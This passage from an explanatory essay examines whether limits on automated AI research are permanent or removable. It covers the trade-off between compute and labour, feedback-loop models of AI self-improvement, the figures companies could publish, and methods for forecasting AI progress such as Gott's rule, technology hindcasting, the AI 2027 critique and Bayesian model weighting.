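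Observing how much compute agents use is less informative. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, even when comparing only runs of the same agent and model. But an agent may carry on for longer because its search is going well, so this doesn't show that extra compute caused the better scores. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation fell to 0.12. The drop may reflect diminishing returns, but a correlation also tends to shrink when the runs being compared differ less in compute use.

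Varying the budget can also reveal a limit that comes from the test itself. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An evaluator who gives every task the same number of tokens may see a model fail at long tasks that it could have finished with more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 per cent, and that newer models gained the most. Anyone willing to pay for more inference compute could remove that part of the limit.

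Even when a larger budget no longer helps, the next model may get further. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, compare research agents to people picking apples. Each new generation can reach a higher branch, picks it clean and then stops. METR's agents, which ran out of improvements to NanoGPT after a few thousand dollars, may have found only the improvements within their generation's reach. METR could test this by giving several generations of agents the same task and the same range of budgets. A plateau that rose with each generation would suggest a removable limit, while one that stayed in place would suggest that the task had little left to improve.

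### From small experiments to large models

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Suppose researchers rank twenty new methods in small models and then test all of them at a hundred times the scale. If the ranking stays the same, small experiments can identify the best methods, and a shortage of compute for experiments matters less. If the ranking changes a lot, researchers need large experiments or a better way to extrapolate from small ones.

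The choice of methods could bias this test. Researchers usually drop ideas that fail in small models, so the twenty candidates might not include any that work only at scale. Researchers could instead start from methods known to work in large models and check whether tests on small models would have revealed their value. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research of this kind at the University of Chicago. The researchers concluded that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

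If that holds generally, a compute shortage would be hard to work around. But Gundlach and colleagues later detected the Transformer's advantage in tiny models. A gain that grows with scale may still grow predictably, so researchers might be able to estimate it for a large model by measuring it at several small sizes.

Ho and Whitfill also propose training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, in every combination, to see how much of the improvement comes from the algorithms and how much from the data. They say they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of the improvement came from better data. The dispute would then be about whether AI systems can produce good data themselves.

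Testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier eventually requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. A short experiment could make a removable limit look permanent, because researchers who lose half their chips for three months will probably keep their old methods and get less done. Over three years, they might develop methods that need less compute. The experiment could also make compute seem less important than it is, if the researchers with few chips can use discoveries made elsewhere by researchers with many.

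### Laboratories short of chips

US restrictions on selling the most advanced AI chips to China have created something like a natural experiment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* asks how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek's apparent success may not show that clever researchers can do without the missing chips.

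The comparison doesn't establish that. DeepSeek already knew a model like o1 was possible, and reproducing a result usually takes fewer failed experiments than finding it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute at Chinese companies, as they did at OpenAI. The gap in compute between two companies' final runs could therefore be much larger or smaller than the gap in their total research compute.

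A better comparison would track the same laboratory before and after its chip supply tightened, with yearly figures for staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency kept growing at the old rate while experiment compute stayed flat, compute would look replaceable. The laboratory would also need to make its own discoveries, because one that relies on a leader's discoveries can keep up as long as the leader has enough chips.

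Ho and Whitfill suggest using past events in another way, by checking whether software advances come mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work. If researchers kept making discoveries after moving to a laboratory with fewer chips, talent would look like the scarcer input. But good researchers tend to join companies with plenty of compute, so there may be few such moves to study.

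### What spending reveals

A company's budget is evidence of what limits it now. If an extra pound spent on compute added more to research than an extra pound spent on staff, a well-run company would move money from staff to compute until the two gains were equal. Suppose a company has done this and spends £67 of every £100 on compute. Suppose also that adding 1 per cent to everything, which costs an extra £1 for every £100, would produce 1 per cent more research. Adding 1 per cent to compute alone would cost 67p, and since every extra pound adds the same amount, it would produce about 0.67 per cent more research.

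Ho and Whitfill made this calculation for OpenAI. They guessed that compute took between 59 and 75 per cent of its research spending, which implies that compute and labour both limited research to some degree. What a company would pay for one more chip or one more researcher gives the same kind of information. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the company misjudges its needs, its spending shares reflect what it believes about the value of each input rather than their actual value.

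Even a perfect budget describes only the effect of a small change. The next table shows how much 1 per cent more labour adds to research effort, again with equal weights:

| Labour relative to compute | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 0.09% | 0.44% | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| 100 times | 0.01% | 0.37% | 0.50% | 0.91% |

At the start, labour receives half the budget in all four cases. A hundredfold increase in labour makes further labour almost worthless in one case and nearly the only thing worth buying in another. We can't distinguish these cases from today's spending shares, but we might be able to from how the shares change. If AI makes research labour much cheaper and labour's share of spending falls, labour and compute are probably complements; if labour's share rises, they are probably substitutes.

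OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This may be evidence for substitution, but it is hard to interpret without the starting share, because a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have very different implications from a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent. AI models also learned to do more kinds of work over the same period. Once a model can write a whole program, a company has good reason to use it more, even if every program still needs a large experiment to test it.

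### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, about 15 per cent more research effort for each index point, comes from following a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency round the loop in AI research. The loop has three links:

1. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points.
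2. Each extra point raises research effort by some percentage, x.
3. Each 1 per cent of extra research effort eventually raises efficiency by r per cent, and r is about 1.

The original 1 per cent therefore produces a further gain of 0.065 × x × r per cent. If r is 1, this gain exceeds 1 per cent when x is above about 15, and each trip round the loop then adds more than the last.

At their rough estimate of 9, the first 1 per cent leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 per cent. Feedback this strong would eventually more than double the progress that comes from growing compute and staff, but it would not keep progress accelerating if both stopped growing.

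All three links are uncertain. The 0.065 figure comes from Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help far more at large scale, which casts doubt on that assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, but they had no data on how much companies spend on running AI agents for research. If that spending has grown very fast, effort has grown faster than they assumed and r is lower than their estimate, unless efficiency growth has sped up too. The comparison also works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it becomes unreliable when an acceleration begins.

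The estimate of x is the weakest, because it relies on the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. If people account for a third of research spending and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The two models that Cunningham and colleagues compared are 16 points apart, so that is 3 per cent a point. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same gap would be 2 to 4 per cent a point even without adjusting for people's share of spending.

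An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10 per cent in total, the last eight must have raised it more than 3.6-fold to reach the reported total, or about 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

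They also describe a way to estimate x, the percentage by which one more index point raises research effort, from spending. It is roughly 100γS, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents and γ measures the value of a more capable agent compared with that of more agents. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, x reaches 15 when companies spend about half their research budget on running agents. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. With the higher estimate of r, about 2.1, the required share falls to between a quarter and a half. Companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing S.

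If x is below 15, feedback can't sustain an acceleration on its own at present. Progress can still continue as long as companies add compute and staff, and the next models may raise x, so a low value is not evidence of a ceiling. A value above 15 wouldn't show that the acceleration would last, because AI might be speeding up work on a part of training that already runs at half its maximum efficiency and can therefore improve only twofold. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note published by METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

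### Fast progress without feedback

A company that doubles its spending on chips will probably improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to separate such progress from feedback. His model has a reproduction number, which works much like R₀ in an epidemic:

R = χa / h

Here *a* measures how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction *χ* is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and *h* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if *R* is below 1, its effects die away.

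Suppose a is 2, χ is 0.4 and h is 1, so R is 0.8. If the company then speeds up its code review and χ rises to 0.6, R becomes 1.2. Slow review had been limiting the loop, which now amplifies itself even though the model is no better.

More compute or staff, by contrast, don't necessarily change R. In Burtsev's simplest version, they bring new discoveries sooner but also use up the easy ones sooner, so progress can be fast even when R is 0.8. A rise in R above 1 can also go unnoticed. A small gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in the time an improvement takes to reach the next model and help with research again, however fast the research is. If that cycle takes six months and R is 1.2, the gain needs almost two years to double. Time horizons have been doubling about every seven months or faster, so such a slow effect would be hard to see in them.

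Burtsev concludes that researchers can't tell from the slope of a capability chart whether progress amplifies itself. They would have to measure, over several generations of models, whether each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next one.

The model can also help locate the cause when feedback weakens. If χ falls, useful work is getting stuck between the idea and the finished AI model, perhaps in review or in the queue for chips, and a company may be able to fix that. If h rises, good ideas within the current approach may be running out. Even that limit may be removable, because in the model a new architecture or training method can make further progress possible and raise R again.

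So far this is a guide to what researchers should measure. Burtsev says existing data doesn't separate a, χ and h, and he chose the values in his simulations for illustration. In one simulation, R never reaches 1, but feedback still brings an arbitrary milestone forward from year 24 to about year 21.

### What companies would have to publish

Most of the missing figures exist only inside AI companies, if anyone has collected them. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish, including the training compute of recent models, the results of trials that measure how much a better model helps researchers, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents. They would also like companies to count researchers separately from engineers, and senior staff separately from junior staff.

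Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making some of this reporting compulsory. Companies would send governments and independent auditors standard figures on research bottlenecks, the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic progress. Companies would also report how they oversee the AI systems they use internally. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report.

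Anthropic and OpenAI published more in 2026 than before, but their figures match these requests only in part:

| What outsiders need | What it would help to estimate | What companies published |
|---|---|---|
| How research spending is divided | What limits research now, and the strength of feedback | OpenAI: 100-fold growth in the share of research compute used for internal coding |
| Share of research that AI does | How far automation has gone | Anthropic: 26 per cent of work with only high-level supervision in August |
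| Gain in productivity from a better model | The value of x | Anthropic: staff estimate of a fourfold gain over having no AI |
| Training compute of recent models | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Very little since 2024 |

All the company figures in the table are self-reported. The fourfold gain is the median answer from 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on employees' most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it might overlook the kinds of mistake that Claude tends to make.

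Trials with a comparison group can help check such estimates. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 study which found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. That result is too old to describe current models, but a company could repeat the trial with each new model. It could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its teams for a few weeks while the rest kept the old one, which would produce a much better estimate of x than a survey.

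A series of figures over time would also be more useful than a single one. If the share of research that AI does stopped rising at 60 per cent through several generations of models, while companies kept raising pay for human researchers, the need for human judgement would begin to look like a lasting limit. If the share kept rising and that pay fell, the limit would look removable. Companies could produce either pattern by changing what they count as research, so that definition would have to stay fixed.

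Companies may want to impress investors with a high figure or reassure regulators with a low one. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside some companies, as the United States does with nuclear power stations.

Figures from one company might still miss feedback between companies. In Burtsev's model, improvements can pass between companies that learn from each other. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads, in the next round, to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Alone, each company's gains would die away. But if both start with a gain of 1, each gains 1.1 in the next round, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. To detect this, an auditor would need comparable figures from both companies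 and some measure of how much each learns from the other.

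## What probabilities should a forecaster give in the meantime?

AI companies have published few of the figures that forecasters could use to tell a permanent limit from a removable one, but governments, investors and people choosing a career have to act on some estimate now. A forecaster can estimate the probability from the age of the trend, the record of other technologies or a model of how AI research works. These methods all rely on assumptions that are easy to miss and can give very different answers.

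### How long the trend has lasted

*Lindy's law* is the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. The physicist J. Richard Gott published an argument for a similar rule in 1993.

Suppose a trend is a years old and will last T years in total. If the forecaster is not looking at it at a special moment, the share of its life that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of this is

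P(trend ends within t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

When t equals a, the chance is one half, so the median time remaining is the trend's present age. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves some chance that the trend will last an enormously long time.

Alexander applies the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22 per cent, or 2/(7 + 2). He offers this as a default for people who find AI progress a complete mystery, and thinks it is better to understand what produces the trend. The rule also gives a very wide range. Gott's 95 per cent range for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, which for a seven-year trend is about two months to 273 years.

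The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, about two years before Alexander wrote. A later Epoch AI analysis dates the current linear trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

| Start of the trend | Age when Alexander wrote | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
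|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| April 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |
| September 2024 | about 1.6 years | 56% | 76% |

The formula can't determine which of these rows to use. A forecaster has to judge whether the later acceleration is part of the same trend, which would support using 2019, or the start of a new one, which would support using 2024.

The 50 per cent in the table is the chance that the trend changes, not the chance of a plateau. The last change was a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the index's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. If growth fell back to the old rate tomorrow, the index would still gain about 16 points over two years, compared with about 30 at the newer rate. To predict how high the index will go, a forecaster would also need to estimate the growth rate after the change.

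The same reasoning works even less well for the level of a curve. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a sigmoid spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so an observer is unlikely to find it close to halfway up. For example, a logistic curve that starts at a millionth of its ceiling and at first doubles every year takes about 20 years to reach half the ceiling, but only about three to rise from a quarter to three quarters. Sandberg and colleagues think Gott's principle can be applied, with caution, to the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known.

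### Six old dogs

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning doesn't support predictions about anything whose age we know. Among things in progress picked at random, without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But that doesn't mean a particular one whose age we know has an even chance of reaching twice that age.

Once forecasters know the age, they should start from what they already believed about how long such things last. They discard every lifetime shorter than the present age and rescale the rest. If Π(x) is the chance, judged beforehand, that the trend lasts at least x years, then

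P(trend ends within t) = 1 − Π(a + t)/Π(a)

This equals Gott's t/(a + t) if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x, a distribution with no typical lifetime. Other assumptions give different probabilities. For example, a trend with a 10 per cent risk of ending each year has a 19 per cent chance of ending within two years, whether it is two years old or seven.

Caves tested how far Gott trusted his own rule. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were more than ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of these six, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, and when Caves checked with the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died.

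The bets were attractive because people know roughly how long dogs live. Caves concludes that forecasters should use Gott's rule only when they can't identify any relevant time scale. Forecasters can identify several for AI. New chip factories take years to build, and training datasets are growing fast enough to exhaust the supply of human text within a few years. These time scales don't give a date for the end of the trend, but they are reasons not to forecast it with Gott's rule.

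The rule has some merit. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Kierland and Monton (2005) find problems with Gott's argument but defend the idea that a greater age often makes a longer future more likely. Suppose half of all trends are fragile, with a 50 per cent risk of ending each year, and half are robust, with a 10 per cent risk. A new trend has a 47 per cent chance of ending within two years. If it survives those two years, its chance of ending within the next two falls to 32 per cent. After seven years, the two-year chance is 20 per cent, because nearly all the fragile trends have ended by then.

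This is a reason to give some weight to AI's long record since 2019, but how much depends on whether the causes of that record still operate. If reasoning models replaced an older source of progress that was running out, the five years before them provide little evidence about how long the new source will last.

### The record of other technologies

Forecasters can also check how well extrapolating recent progress would have predicted other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, mainly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most were chemicals, but they also included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and milk.

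They tested forecasts by *hindcasting*. For each technology, they pretended to be at some date in the past, calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years, and projected it forward. They then compared the projection with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

To predict how large the errors should be, they treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

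(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

This is measured relative to the estimated yearly variance of the technology's cost, so that noisy and steady technologies can be compared. The term τ comes from future shocks. The term τ²/m comes from errors in the estimated rate, which do more damage the further ahead the forecaster projects them. The square root gives a typical error, in multiples of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation:

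| Years ahead | Rate estimated from 5 yearly changes | Rate estimated from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Their data included sudden changes of trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though far fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

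Farmer and Lafond made such a forecast for solar panel prices, using 33 years of data up to 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, and gave a roughly 5 per cent chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents a watt, compared with 82 cents in 2013, with a typical error of nearly a factor of three in either direction.

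AI capability probably does not belong in the same class. Farmer and Lafond studied the cost of a fixed product, such as a watt of solar capacity. The closest equivalents in AI are the price of computing power and the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability. Time horizons and index points measure growing ability instead, and nobody has a comparable collection of 53 older technologies scored on such scales.

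AI is also changing faster than anything in their data. The cost of DNA sequencing, their fastest-improving technology, halved about every ten months, while AI time horizons have doubled every seven months or less. Faster technologies in the data were also less predictable, so a forecaster who used the average technology's forecast error would probably be overconfident. Unlike AI, none of the 53 technologies could do part of the research needed to improve itself.

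The choice of technologies makes the record look better than it would have looked to a forecaster at the time. Farmer and Lafond used each full series, including the years they later forecast, to decide which technologies were improving. They dropped 13, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. Someone forecasting early in nuclear power's history could not have known to leave it out.

The study still helps in judging how wide a forecast's range should be. Seven years of data don't justify a narrow range for ten years ahead, however smooth the line has been. Agreement between two ways of extrapolating shouldn't narrow the range much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the passage of time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar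 amount.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The cost of an unchanging product can fall along a smooth curve, but AI progress often means doing something new. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI), argues that forecasters need different methods for the two kinds of progress. If AI can already do a task with minimal competence, extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast it will improve. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, he recommends asking what they would require, including how much computing and training data, and how many resources it takes to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

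Erdil points to a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. It didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. Someone who projected the table forward would have expected better versions of the same things.

Erdil criticises a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu on the same grounds. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate from studies of existing systems. If language models could affect 20 per cent of work, and automating 23 per cent of that were worth the cost, AI would do 4.6 per cent of all work. Saving about 15 per cent of the cost of those tasks would add less than 1 per cent to output. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models but not for ten years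 of AI progress.

His distinction matters for the disputed limits on AI research. AI systems have a long, measurable record of making training code run faster, so a forecaster can extrapolate from it. Forecasters have much less evidence about how well AI systems can choose a research programme that will pay off in two years. A low success rate today doesn't show that judgement is a permanent limit, because programming wasn't on Ng's list in 2016.

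Erdil's alternative also needs assumptions. He argues that the human brain is proof that some learning algorithm can produce human-level ability, and that AI developers still need to find one as good. He estimates that developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ computing operations in total, and that evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ to arrive at the brain. He then assumes that the number of operations needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between the developers' total and the upper limit for evolution.

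If developers started from 10³⁰, they have 15 powers of ten left to cover. A thousandfold increase in total computation by 2030 would cover three of them, so the chance of human-level AI by then is 3/15, or 20 per cent. Erdil halves this to 10 per cent to allow for mistakes in the model. He thinks the true chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

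The result depends mostly on the choice to spread the probability evenly. Suppose a forecaster accepted all his physical estimates but gave a 50 per cent chance that the answer lay in the next five powers of ten. Before any halving, the chance by 2030 would be 30 per cent. If the forecaster gave those five powers only a 10 per cent chance, it would be 6 per cent. Measuring the brain cannot show which of these is right.

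### Guesses inside a detailed model

Such guesses can be harder to spot in more detailed models. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It included a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time horizons into the future and gave 45 per cent weight to growth faster than exponential.

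A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The code was only about 300 lines long, which titotal did not consider a fault in itself. Titotal objected that the model's assumptions had neither a strong theoretical justification nor enough support from past data for people to base life decisions on them.

A small assumption about the shape of growth is enough to move such a forecast by years. Suppose that the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months, and compare three ways in which it might continue:

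| Each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent shorter | 4 months | 3.6 months | 26 months |
| The same | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 10 per cent longer | 4 months | 4.4 months | 64 months |

Ten doublings would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to about eight years of full-time work. The time taken by the second doubling differs by only a few weeks between the rows, far too little to detect in METR's data. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day.

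Kwa and colleagues noted that an AI that matches experts at everything would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project defends faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that horizons can become infinite only if growth speeds up. This is a reasonable argument about the end of the process, but a forecaster can't use it to work out whether the speed-up begins at horizons of a day or a decade.

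Its forecasters accepted that the code contained errors and paid titotal $500 for finding some of them. After they addressed the problems that titotal and another critic raised, the median date for a superhuman coder in this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. Neither median date has arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but a correction of more than two years shows that the precision of the original forecast meant little.

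They answered the broader complaint by saying that people who reject such models still have to guess, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers can see which inputs are measurements. Publishing the code let outsiders find mistakes that they could not have found in a bare opinion. The group's next model, released in December 2025, treats one possible limit more explicitly. It combines coding labour and experiment compute in the kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu used, though the elasticity is still partly a judgement.

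### When two models fit equally well

Forecasters who can't choose between a model with a limit and one without it can use both, weighted by how plausible they find each. *Bayes' rule* says how evidence should change the weights:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data if there is no limit ÷ chance of the data if there is a limit)

If the data are equally likely under both models, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. For example, Sandberg and colleagues' curves start out the same, so a forecaster who began with even odds between two ceilings still has even odds after a thousand early readings.

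Suppose a forecaster has two models of a research programme whose output is now 1, and gives each model a 50 per cent chance. In the first, output doubles every year for three years, reaching 8. In the second, output grows at the same rate until it reaches a cap of 1.5, where it stays.

The average forecast for the third year is (8 + 1.5)/2 = 4.75, which neither model predicts. A company that prepared for 4.75 would have more than three times the capacity it needed if the outcome were 1.5, and only about 60 per cent of what it needed if the outcome were 8. The forecaster should therefore report an even chance of about 8 and about 1.5, and let the company decide which mistake would harm it less. The company might build enough for 1.5 and pay for an option to expand.

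A forecaster should also state what evidence would change the odds. Suppose a trial with randomly assigned compute budgets gives a result three times as likely without the cap as with it. The odds against the cap then move from 1:1 to 3:1, so the chance of reaching 8 rises to 75 per cent. The average rises to 6.4, which is still not a likely outcome.

A forecaster can even say when ordinary observation will begin to help. In this example, the paths separate when output reaches 1.5, after about seven months. Before then, rapid growth is not evidence against the cap. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's often are, the forecaster may have to wait until uncapped output reaches 3, after about 19 months.

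Two models are not enough if the limit might be removable. In the next table, a third possibility is that the cap holds for two years and growth then resumes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Weight at the start | Weight after output stalls at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit binds | 2 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 0% |
| Removable limit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Permanent limit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% |

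An accurately measured stall at 1.5 rules out unlimited growth over this period, but it doesn't show whether the limit is removable or permanent, because either would produce the same stall. A forecaster who moved all the probability to a permanent limit would repeat the mistake of analysts who saw American oil output fall after 1970 and assumed it could never recover. To tell a removable limit from a permanent one, the forecaster needs evidence about the cause of the stall, such as new chip orders or signs that researchers are learning to manage with smaller experiments.

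Some models make different predictions about data that already exists, and a forecaster can use that data to adjust how much weight each model gets. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to part of the history of four capability measures and scored them on how well they predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, and on those three, two separate straight lines predicted best. This is good evidence against a single steady trend since 2023. It can't show how long the newer line will last, because a line that continues for ten years and one that bends next year would have scored the same.

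A forecaster still has to use judgement to choose the starting weights, drawing on arguments about the mechanism and the record of similar cases, and should publish them so that others can substitute their own. The forecaster should also say whether a conclusion changes when the weight on a permanent limit moves from 20 to 40 per cent, since the evidence so far can't rule out either figure.

### Asking whether before asking when

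A permanent limit makes dates hard to forecast, because some events may never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares specialists' forecasts with those of *superforecasters* (people who have done unusually well at forecasting), deals with this by asking two questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it first asked its expert panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80 per cent.

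The institute then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives by 2100. The median answer was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Reporting only "2050" would leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. Combining the two expert medians gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so the date with an even chance overall is later than 2050.

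The remaining 20 per cent covers more than the chance of a permanent technical limit. It also includes wars, government bans, a lack of interest in paying for the last few occupations, and disagreement among panellists about whether the definition has been met. A panel that wanted to forecast limits would have to ask about these causes separately.

The institute's forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, specialists gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

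The specialists had also given the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, so by Bayes' rule a reader who had trusted both groups equally should have moved to odds of almost four to one in favour of the specialists. That is a large shift for one question, particularly because both groups thought the result unlikely. The question also concerns a task whose answers people can mark, and a forecaster who has been too cautious about mathematics may not be too cautious about research judgement.
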